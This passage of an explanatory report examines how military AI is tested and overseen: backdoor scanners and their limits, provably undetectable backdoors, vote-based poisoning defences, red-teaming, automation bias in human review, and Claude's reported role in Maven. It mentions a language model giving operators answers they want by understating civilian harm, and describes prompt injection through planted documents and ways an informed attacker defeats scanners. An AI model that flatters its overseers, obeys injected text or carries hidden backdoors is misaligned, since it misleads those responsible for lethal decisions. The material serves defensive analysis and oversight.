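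Weight analysis, one of two methods that emerged, looks for statistical oddities in the model's internal numbers without running the model. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the scanner has a reference set to learn from. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect.

Trigger inversion works backward from the model's answers. In its basic form for pictures, a program does the following:

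for each answer t, find the smallest patch δ that makes f_θ(x with δ) = t for most pictures x

It should take a large change to the images to make a clean model label almost any vehicle a "civilian lorry". If a tiny patch is enough, the model probably has a backdoor. Searching for such a patch requires sample inputs and a lot of computing, and it assumes that the trigger is small and consistent. Reese and colleagues describe this as arguably the program's most successful approach.

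The table gives the best listed trigger-inversion result for some of the rounds. The score, AUC, is the chance that a scanner rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect scanner scores 1.

| Task of the scanned models | Round | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Judging the tone of a text | March 2021 | 0.95 |
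| Detecting objects in images | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Detecting objects in images | February 2023 | 0.93 |
| Spotting hostile network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Generating text | April 2024 | 1.00 |

The object-detection scores are encouraging, since military recognisers are object detectors too. The perfect score for text models is less reassuring because that round included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When evaluators ran the four leading scanners, all with perfect scores, on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely and at worst were roughly as good as guessing. This matters because an attacker whose trigger will appear on hundreds of vehicles may accept one that works half the time. Weaker backdoors did not always defeat scanners, however. In an earlier round on models that answer questions, the median loss was under 0.05.

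The scanners also tended to be specific to the round they were built for. Many handled new model designs but were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model's parameters. The final report says little about models with more than seven billion parameters or about AI agents.

False alarms were a persistent problem, partly because a clean model's accidental shortcuts, such as responding to the concrete under a propane tank, can look like backdoors. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural trojans. An enemy who discovers one can exploit it without having poisoned anything, so a false alarm about sabotage can still reveal a real weakness in the model.

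Scanners published since then have similar gaps. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack, a scanner for language models, tries to make a model repeat poisoned examples it has memorised, then looks for recurring strings that could be triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean results still allow a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%, by the reasoning behind the 3/n bound. Even at a 5% rate, a buyer who scanned 1,000 models, ten of them with backdoors, would catch about nine of the ten and wrongly flag about 50 clean models.

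The scanner also depends on the model reproducing its poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter and found that only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. Some poisoned models have no trigger string to find, because a whole type of task sets off the bad behavior. In *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a publicly released trigger scanner flagged none of 18 such models, although the text it extracted from each one contained fragments of the planted content.

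*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports a scanner that examines only a model's internal numbers. In tests on two small language models, it recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. An attacker who knew how the scanner worked could defeat it completely without weakening the backdoor. Any military that relies on a published scanner should expect an enemy to have read about it.

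Even if a scan detects a backdoor, nobody can yet remove it and be certain that it is gone. Reese and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems. Starting again from data and models of known origin is safer, if the army has them.

### Where scanning reaches its limit

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the model's answers will reveal. It also proves that, for some kinds of model, even full access to the weights and training data does not help detect the backdoor.

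That attacker runs the training, as a dishonest contractor might. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that someone who can only slip mislabelled examples into the data has less power, because they cannot install a trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. If ordinary training can learn the rule from the attacker's labelled examples, a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too.

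But the defender must first obtain those examples, which usually come from exercises or from investigating an attack that has already happened. The result applies to identifying the trigger, not to detecting that a backdoor exists. It is a reason to have a trusted party run the training, even when outsiders supply some of the data.

### A defence with a proof

Some defences limit the effect of poisoned data without having to find it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a method of that name, in which the defender splits the training data into k separate shares, trains one model on each and combines the models' predictions by vote. A fixed formula assigns each example to a share using only the example's own contents, so a poisoned example cannot change where the others go. Inserting or deleting one example therefore affects only one share and changes at most one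 vote.

If 11 models, each trained on a separate share of the data, classify the same vehicle, eight might vote "military truck" and three "tank". In the worst case, an attacker who corrupts one share fully controls the model trained on it and can switch its vote from truck to tank, making the count 7 to 4. With two corrupted shares the count is 6 to 5, and "truck" still wins. With three it is 5 to 6. This answer is therefore safe against any two corrupted shares, however the attacker corrupts them.

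Each corrupted share can take one vote from the leader and give it to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. So in general:

corrupted shares tolerated = (votes for the leader − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

If the lead is an even number and ties go to the runner-up, the answer is one lower. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, because the original leaves one share and the new version may land in another. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors if the trigger works only when training data has been poisoned.

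The method reduces accuracy because each model sees only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi tested it on 39,209 photographs of German traffic signs. With 50 shares, the vote was right on 89.2% of test pictures, and for half of the test pictures it was guaranteed to stay right even if 20 training examples were inserted or deleted. With 100 shares, accuracy fell to 55.9% and the guarantee for half of the pictures covered only four examples, since models trained on so little data rarely gave the same answer.

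The loss would be greater with a small military dataset. Splitting the 1,456 vehicle pictures in the TNO experiment among 50 models would leave each with about 29. A guarantee against 250 poisoned documents, the number that planted a simple backdoor in language models, would require a lead of at least 500 votes, and so at least 500 models, each trained on its own share of the data. Most of this loss may be unavoidable. If the unproven conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is right, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

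This defence works much better if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn from all the pictures, and the defender splits only the labels. On the traffic signs, 400 shares gave 95.8% accuracy and a median guarantee against 176 changed labels. This could suit an army that records its own footage and pays contractors to label it. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) gets stronger guarantees from few shares by analysing how each voting model works internally, though its exact method applies to very wide networks.

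Voting among models often protects more than the proof guarantees. In one test in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), an attack that manipulated 10% of a preference dataset succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.49% of the time against a vote of 20 models.

The argument about separate shares does not apply if all 50 voters start from the same tampered pretrained model, because one act of tampering then reaches every vote. This gap in the guarantee matters for military systems. Training every voter from scratch would close it but would require far more data than most programs have. The proof also shows only that a limited amount of poison will not change the answer, which may be wrong even without poison.

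### Attacking the whole system

A red team plays the enemy and attacks a complete system, including its sensors and communications. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has set up a program called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) to do this for military AI. Its program page describes the operational security risks of such systems as "largely unknown", because researchers have usually tested attacks in much more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield. Program manager Nathaniel Bastian says in DARPA's announcement that no well-developed capability exists to assess the AI systems now deployed.

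DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes a plan for a red team to attack a ground vehicle that has colour cameras and laser ranging, and a drone that has colour and thermal cameras. The team must consider effects on several sensors, which makes the test harder and more realistic, since paint that fools a colour camera may have no effect on a thermal one. The team will also get different amounts of information about the systems, so that evaluators can compare what an uninformed enemy and a well-informed one could achieve.

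*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military and Aerospace Electronics, February 2026) reported that BAE Systems had won a $3.9 million contract under DARPA's SABER program. DARPA does not appear to have published any results yet.

A red team can prove that a system has a weakness by breaking it, but if the team fails, that shows only that those people could not break it with the time and access they had. The team's attempts are not a random sample of what an enemy will try, so the 3/n bound does not apply to them.

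### Watching the system in use

After a model is fielded, a unit can keep records of its inputs and outputs, the operator's decisions, and anything learned later about the target. A run of unusually low scores, or growing disagreement between the model and a second sensor, can reveal distribution shift before it does much harm.

Monitors can also watch a language model's internal signals. TrojAI evaluators trained simple detectors on these signals. On the same scale as the scanners, the detectors scored 0.998 when the attacker's text came directly after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites scores above 0.99 for similar detectors that had never seen the hidden trigger, though on models that researchers had built for the purpose. Both results come from text models and may not carry over to a recogniser on a drone.

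False reports are easier to catch than misses. An officer checking the video may notice that a model has marked a farm truck as a launcher, but when the model misses a launcher that carries a trigger, no alert appears and nobody has a reason to look. To check for misses, a unit can give analysts a random sample of the frames in which the model found nothing. If they check 300 independent frames and find no missed vehicle, the 3/n bound puts misses at no more than about 1% of such frames. Real launchers may appear in far fewer frames than that, so a model that misses all of them could still pass this check.

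Monitoring also requires getting data back from the weapon. A weapon without a radio link, like the drone that investigators described in Zaporizhzhia, sends no data during flight, so the crew can at best learn something to use in the next launch. Saved inputs from failures are still valuable because, under Kaneko's argument, a defender needs labelled examples of this kind to reconstruct a trigger.

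### Why an update weakens old evidence

The 3,000 clean trials tested one particular model. Retraining changes the model's internal numbers, θ, and may change its answers anywhere, including on pictures it used to get right. Strictly speaking, the count of clean trials starts again at zero for the new version. If a new version arrived every 30 days, the pace set by a Pentagon target that a later section covers, testers would need 100 fresh and correctly labelled trials every day to keep the bound at 0.1%. Running the old test again takes less work and will catch some new errors, but developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes the same pictures gradually turn the test into training data.

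Some of the old evidence does carry over, and testers can work out how much by running both versions on the same pictures:

failure rate of new version ≤ failure rate of old version + share of pictures on which they disagree

If the old bound was 0.1% and the versions disagree on 2% of pictures, the new failure rate could be as high as 2.1%. People can then check the disputed pictures, about 200 in every 10,000, to lower this bound. This works only for conditions that the pictures cover, because a trigger that appears in none of them causes no disagreement.

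Scan results also go out of date. In the aerial experiment by Jin and colleagues, the backdoor stayed dormant until fine-tuning, so testing the starting model would have revealed little, even with the right trigger. Changing the training settings can also take a model outside the range in which a scanner has proved reliable. The guarantee from partition voting applies only to one fixed training set, so the defender has to recalculate it when the data changes.

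Armies still need to update their models, because the enemy will change its camouflage and a model that never changes will get worse at finding what is under it. How much retesting an update needs depends on what changed. A corrected map label may need very little, but a new starting model needs much more because it replaces nearly everything that the earlier trials examined, even if the product keeps its name and the operator's screen looks the same.

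## Whether the people in charge can catch a wrong output

Errors that testing misses reach the person who reviews the system's output. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in spring 2026 that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones, according to *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026). Some Democrats in Congress were then asking whether AI had contributed to the February strike on a school in Minab, Iran. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Hegseth and the witnesses could both be right, because a person can approve a target without having any control. Whether they have control depends on how often they would reject a wrong target.

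### What a reviewer needs

Suppose an officer's screen shows "rocket launcher, 0.91" for an object that is really a farm truck. To reject the entry, she needs time to look and evidence from a different source, because even an hour of study will not help much if she has only the picture the model misclassified. She also needs to know where the system tends to fail, for example that it confuses trucks with launchers in snow, and she needs the authority to refuse without having to prove the machine wrong.

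Independent evidence is the hardest of these to judge, because several reports can agree and still be wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos describes a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. No AI was involved. The intercepts may have primed everyone to see an enemy, in which case the three reports were weaker evidence than three independent ones would have been. Software that merges feeds can similarly make one sensor's mistake look like several separate reports. It could also flag contradictions, which Ramos thinks might have changed the outcome that day.

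The reviewer controls few of these conditions. An officer on shift cannot add a second sensor, for example. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is fielded. That is a little too strong, since a commander can still add staff or allow more time for review.

### The arithmetic of review

Let N be the number of nominated targets, e the share that are wrong and c the share of wrong ones that the reviewer catches. Then:

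wrong targets approved = N × e × (1 − c)

If 100 of 1,000 nominated targets are wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of the wrong ones, 20 get through. A reviewer who checks against the same corrupted source might catch only 10%, letting 90 through. If this reviewer rejects nothing else, 90 of the 990 approved targets are wrong, or 9.1%, compared with 10% without any review.

Adding a second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes. If each catches 80% of wrong targets and their misses are unrelated, the second reviewer reduces the 20 that the first missed to four. If both rely on the corrupted source, the second may miss exactly what the first missed, leaving all 90 wrong targets in place, each with two recorded approvals.

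A more accurate model can make the final result worse if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a model picks 100 wrong targets and reviewers catch 80, so 20 get through. An update then halves the errors to 50, but reviewers now rarely see a mistake and catch only half of them, so 25 get through. These numbers are invented, but the effect has some support. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a research review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

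The catch rate alone is not a good measure of a reviewer, because someone who rejects everything catches every error but also discards 900 good nominations. Rejecting good advice from an algorithm is called algorithm aversion, and in air defence it can be as deadly as trusting bad advice.

### Patriot and Aegis

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. The two shootdowns were among only 11 Patriot launches, according to Breaking Defense. In a third incident, coalition forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site.

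Patriot follows rules that people wrote, so these were not failures of machine learning, but they are the best-documented military cases of people failing to stop a wrong classification. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how Patriot works. The radar tracks an object, and either an operator or the software assigns it an identity such as friend, unknown or hostile. They base this on the object's position, speed, electronic emissions and answer to a radio query called identification friend or foe (IFF). In semi-automatic mode, the software then ranks the threats and an operator decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the system fires at anything that meets the set criteria unless an operator halts it.

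Failures in the automated tracking and in IFF contributed to both shootdowns. Army guidance from 2002 had made automatic engagement the default because a crew facing a ballistic missile has very little time. A 2005 Defense Science Board review found a chain of human and machine failures, and judged the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software badly suited to the mission. Critics of the training said it emphasised "rote drills" over high-level judgment. The system's success in the 1991 Gulf War had given crews another reason to trust it.

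Semi-automatic mode did not prevent all of the mistaken attacks, because in some of the incidents a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified track. Breaking Defense notes that the F-18 was shot down after the Army had introduced measures meant to put people firmly in control. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

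The US Navy's Aegis system has very similar modes, but the Navy runs it differently. Several qualified sailors help identify each track, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the IFF equipment might be faulty and told them to have as many aircraft as possible look at a contact that did not answer. If time was short and no correct answer came, they must assume the contact was an enemy, so a crew could follow the manual and still shoot down an airliner with a broken transponder.

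In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes, which used the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Later analysis found that Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft. The crew were fighting Iranian ships at the time and had been warned of an attack that weekend, and they reported a descending military aircraft. The passengers would probably have lived if the crew had relied on the Aegis data.

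Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's rules and training can bias people toward trusting the machine or toward trusting human judgement, and that either bias can cause deaths. The cases support that conclusion, but they cannot show which service had the safer practice, because they are a handful of accidents in different wars, with no count of how often crews and their systems corrected each other's errors. Experiments can supply such counts, but the decisions in them are much less realistic.

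### Nine thousand adults and a row of aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide from an aircraft's shape whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more rounds in which part of the aircraft was obscured and they had only seven or ten seconds to look.

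After each answer, most participants received advice and could change it. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and was randomly right or wrong. The adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. These variations made eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no advice and kept their first answer.

Participants who received advice changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with somewhat more, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. If the same pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course on AI might make them more likely to defer to an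 AI than no course would.

However, the curve counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it does not directly measure mistakes. The participants also had good reason to want help. During practice they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than guessing between the two possible answers. It is reasonable for someone in that position to follow a well-tested adviser, but an analyst who can tell two aircraft apart has more to lose by deferring.

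### Experiments with military participants

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 members of the earlier public sample of similar age who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice and the public in 9.0%. When only trials with wrong advice are counted and the results are adjusted for differences such as practice scores, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

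The difference between cadets and the public is large, but its cause is uncertain. Cadets receive training in AI and military decision-making, volunteered for the study, and scored 77% in practice, compared with 52% for the public. The adjustment for practice scores makes skill a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

Cadets and the public rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, about 44% and 45% of trials. Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, though they acknowledge that it could reflect participants' confidence in their first answers. But the rates may be too high because of which trials were counted. They describe the analysis as limited to advice that contradicted the first answer, but it covers 516 cadet trials, close to the 524 expected if it included all the easier rounds with AI advice. The 44% therefore probably includes many cadets who were already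 right and had nothing to change. Including those rounds would also make the rates for wrong advice look too low, because a person whose first answer was already wrong could not be misled. This would matter less for the finding that cadets were misled less often than the public.

Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, 8.5% of the time against 4.6%. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made little difference. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible if the test record is sound. But a backdoored model can also have an excellent test record, and a well-trained officer would then have good reason to trust it.

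The largest experimental study of military personnel is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. Its abstract, reprinted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a replica of a real targeting system. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that he, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross found participants more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was widest when many civilians might be harmed. The study found no evidence of automation bias, but Shereshevsky cautions that it is a single study with clear limitations.

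This is evidence against the assumption that soldiers simply do what the system suggests. But how willing they are to approve targets doesn't show how well they can tell right ones from wrong ones. Someone who rejected a tenth of all nominations at random would look cautious but still approve about 90 of every 100 wrong ones.

More detailed information closed the gap between software and human officers. The abstract describes the effect of explanations as "more thoughtful evaluations". That may be true when the details let an officer test the recommendation. But if the details come from the same corrupted data as the recommendation, they will make a wrong target look better supported, and the officer will be wrong to trust it more.

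Other work suggests that the effect of machine advice depends heavily on the setting. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a project that put participants into realistic simulations of moral decisions, and its findings suggest that people may sometimes give an AI system's output no weight. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, describes flight crews who followed wrong automated cues more often than crews with a paper checklist followed wrong information. The crews with automated cues also talked to each other less before deciding, and a second person does little to help catch an error if the two don't talk.

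None of these experiments shows how people perform after reviewing hundreds of nominations on a night shift. The aircraft studies tested only whether people act on wrong advice. They could not test whether people notice a target or a danger when the machine raises no alert, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

### Lavender

The best-known claims about hurried review concern Lavender, Israeli software that +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call described in April 2024. Relying on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, they reported that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants early in the war. The sources said that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that the person was a man, and that the military knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

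If reviewers checked only that the target was a man, they could hardly have caught the errors that mattered most, because a civilian man wrongly marked as a militant would always pass.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently examine whether each target is lawful. Citing a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024, Kahn and colleagues say the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept.

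That correction would change where the problem lies, but not necessarily make it smaller. If a commander lowers the score needed to put a name on the list, the list gets longer and usually less accurate, and analysts who follow their instructions carefully may still approve many wrong names. Giving analysts more time for each review would not fix a standard of proof that commanders had set too low.

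A hundred analysts working eight-hour days could have given 37,000 names 20 minutes each in about 15 days, so the number of names alone cannot explain 20-second reviews. If reviews were that short, somebody chose to use people and time elsewhere.

The anonymous officers gave inside accounts of practice, while the military's statement describes what its rules require, so both could be partly true. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) note that it is difficult to identify the exact role of such software in a particular use of force without privileged access. On the public record, the 20 seconds and the 10% are serious allegations from people who said they had used the system, not established averages.

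### Is review at this pace only nominal?

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, a War on the Rocks commentary, says that US forces used AI to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. It adds that the Pentagon's Maven program reports having since reached 5,000 in a single day. Many critics conclude from such numbers that human approval of each target is a formality.

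Whether they are right depends on staffing, which can't be determined from the totals. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, or 42 people each working a 12-hour shift, which a large military can provide. For 5,000 targets, it would need about 208 people.

But armies buy this software partly to use fewer people. Kahn and colleagues report that with Maven, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If 20 people each worked a 12-hour shift with no breaks or other duties, they would have about 14 minutes to review each of 1,000 targets, which might be enough to compare a fresh image with a map. With 5,000 targets, they would have under three minutes for each, which would rarely be enough to question where the map came from.

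Defenders of machine assistance can make a good case from the same figures. Software that does the work of 2,000 people frees many of them to check its results, and it can put two conflicting reports side by side, which a tired analyst might never do. The Vincennes crew would have done better to believe their system. West Point's cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public, which is consistent with training having helped. Careful staff with a good system could well make fewer mistakes than either would alone.

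That argument holds only if the military uses some of the saved time for checking, and a commander under pressure will be tempted to use all of it on more targets. The argument is weakest for corrupted data, because training covers only the failures that instructors know about. The critics seem right about any unit that raises its output without adding reviewers or independent sources. They go too far when they infer from speed alone that nobody could have noticed an error, since some errors are obvious within seconds.

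Shereshevsky suggests that a human process might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day. Armies have always left many lawful targets alone, partly because they could not find or strike them all. He worries that AI would remove this practical restraint even if reviewers caught every error. He presents the argument as theoretical, and it concerns how much destruction a military causes rather than whether it hits its intended targets.

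### Measuring the reviewers

A military could test its reviewers in an exercise by planting target nominations it knows to be wrong, without telling them which ones or how many. If it planted 100 errors among 1,000 nominations, it could measure the share of errors the reviewers caught and count the good targets they rejected. Some of the errors should come from a corrupted database that the reviewers also consult, because reviewers who catch random mistakes may still miss these.

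The exercise needs three groups working on the same cases to show whether the software helps: staff without the software, the software without staff, and the two together. If trained staff with the software approve fewer wrong targets than staff alone and find at least as many real ones, the case for using the software at that pace is strong. Repeating the exercise at 30 minutes, three minutes and 20 seconds per target would show where the advantage disappears. If staff catch almost no wrong targets at the pace used in war, review at that pace is nominal, even if the rules require it.

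Records from real operations can give a limit even without planted errors. Reviewers cannot catch more wrong targets than the total number they reject, so:

catch rate ≤ share of nominations rejected / share of nominations that are wrong

If a later investigation of a random sample finds that 10% of nominations were wrong, and the log shows that reviewers rejected 1%, then the reviewers caught at most a tenth of the errors, even if every rejection was correct. A high rejection rate would not by itself show that reviewers caught most errors, since they may have rejected correct nominations.

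The investigators would need evidence that the reviewers did not have, such as a visit to the site or reports from people who live there. If they used only the original database, they would repeat its errors and count wrong targets as correct. Neither the United States nor Israel appears to have published catch rates of this kind for the systems it has used in war.

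## How language models enter planning and command

An officer who reads "rocket launcher, 0.91" can see that it is a machine's score and that it is below 1. Command staffs now also use language models, which may instead give her a paragraph saying that two launchers moved into the tree line overnight and that a battery 12 kilometres away can reach them. The paragraph is easier to use than a list of detections but harder to check, because it merges several claims from different sources.

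### From a question to a plan

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, the software selects one, and the process repeats:

P(answer) = ∏ₜ P( tokenₜ | instructions, question, documents, tokens already written )

This expression includes no step for looking up facts. The model's training ended before tonight's battle began, so any accurate information about tonight in its answer has to come from the documents.

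A staff officer might type, "What could threaten the bridge tonight, and what could we do about it?" The software around the language model first adds standing instructions, such as an instruction to name the source of each claim. A retrieval program then searches the stored reports. A common method turns the question and every report into lists of numbers and fetches the few reports whose numbers are closest to the question's. This finds reports about bridges and threats but doesn't check whether they are true. Other programs add sensor data as text, such as "vehicle, probable launcher, 02:14".

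The model now summarises what it has received and may propose a plan. It may also call other software by writing a request in a fixed format, such as a query for every aircraft within 20 minutes of the bridge. An ordinary program carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Developers call a system an agent when it can repeat this loop many times without human input in between.

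*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, sketches how this might work in targeting. Agents combine intercepted calls, satellite pictures and social media posts into a ranked target list with confidence levels and estimates of civilian harm. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options that use only the aircraft already overhead, and the system warns that their munition has a larger blast radius. A hurried person might have missed that, so the sketch also helps show why staffs want these tools.

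### Where false text gets in

The instructions, the question and the documents all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Developers mark the boundaries and train the model to follow only the instructions, but it learns that distinction from examples and can fail to apply it. An enemy could exploit this with what security researchers call prompt injection. He might leave a line in a document he expects his opponent to capture, instructing any software that reads it to omit vehicle movements near the river.

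The false text does not have to contain an instruction. A few dozen invented posts about a convoy are enough if the retrieval program fetches them, and a single false report can be enough if it arrives at the right moment. By comparison, planting a backdoor through training took 250 documents in the simplest published case, and they had to be in place before training. A false report does not change the model's internal numbers, so scanning the model will not detect it. The damage is easier to repair than a backdoor, because later answers no longer draw on the report once staff delete it, unless an earlier summary has already copied the claim into the database.

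Copying, like merging sensor feeds, can make one claim look like several. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a launcher is at a farm, and a report of one is three times as likely if the launcher is there than if it isn't. One report raises the chance to 25%, and three independent reports raise it to 75%. Three reports that repeat the same post raise it only to 25%, the same as one report. A summary that begins "multiple sources indicate" could describe either set of three reports.

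A summary can also drop an analyst's doubts without any enemy interference. An analyst might write: "Two vehicles under netting, possibly launchers. Image nine days old. Low confidence." The summary "two launchers are under netting at the farm" is fluent and close to the original, but it omits all three warnings. Combining claims can also hide doubt. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the vehicles are launchers, a 70% chance that they are still there and a 90% chance that no civilians are nearby. If the three are independent, the sentence "the launchers are at the farm and the area is clear" has only about a 50% chance of being true, though it expresses no doubt.

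Rosen and Anderson-Samways also describe a failure in which a system gives its operators the answers they want, for instance by understating civilian harm that would complicate the mission. They say researchers have seen the kinds of failures they list in experiments with leading models, but they give no rates for military use. A military could measure how often its system drops caveats with little effort, by giving it a few hundred reports with known caveats and counting how many caveats remain in the summaries. It could also keep each report's date, source and confidence in fixed fields beside the generated text, where the model cannot rephrase them.

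### What Claude did in Maven

The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, is the Pentagon's main software platform for targeting. CSIS, a Washington research institute, reports in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models mark possible targets in live video with yellow boxes. A separate algorithm ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike a target, and the user can order the strike from the same screen.

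Language models came later, through a Palantir product called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. Its tools let users ask questions about documents they upload, build assistants with access to military data, and create new functions without writing code. The language model was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said such models can take in thousands of detections from image recognisers, find patterns over time and help analysts develop courses of action.

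The United States began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, and press reports soon linked Claude to the choice of targets. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays a *Washington Post* report that "the system", meaning Maven, suggested hundreds of targets, gave coordinates and ranked them by importance. The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran*, a reprint of the *Post*'s story, cites three people familiar with Maven who say it provides real-time targeting and prioritisation, and describes Claude as a tool embedded in Maven.

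Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude was an add-on to Maven, whose parts for fusing data and assessing damage are older than any language model. Citing Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, the article adds that Claude helped coordinate the modules that recommended targets but did not directly recommend targets itself. A commentary in War on the Rocks instead says that Maven, running Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets.

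The public record indicates that Claude was part of the software US forces used to produce target lists, where it probably summarised information, answered questions and connected other programs. Nobody has published evidence that it nominated a particular target. Defense One's account matches CSIS's description of Maven's design, while the more dramatic reports mostly attribute to Claude what their sources said about Maven.

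But summarising and recommending overlap in practice. If an analyst asks for the ten most significant changes since yesterday, the summary she gets also determines where she looks first. The War on the Rocks commentary calls this a "triage trap". CSIS describes a Palantir demonstration in which an agent read drone detections and recommended next steps, although a demonstration does not show what units did in Iran.

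An outdated record contributed to the strike on the girls' school in Minab, which killed 175 people by Defense One's count. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base and that a fence had separated it sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. Defense One concludes that the military was choosing targets faster than its staff could verify them. That is plausible, but the error was about ten years old, and staff working more slowly might also have missed it. No public finding has tied the error to Claude. The case does show that a database can give software wrong information even if nobody has tampered with it. Depending on what its designers asked it to check, a language model could make such a record look current by restating it in the present tense, or it could help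 by pointing out that the entry is older than a fence visible in a recent image.

### Who may limit a supplied model

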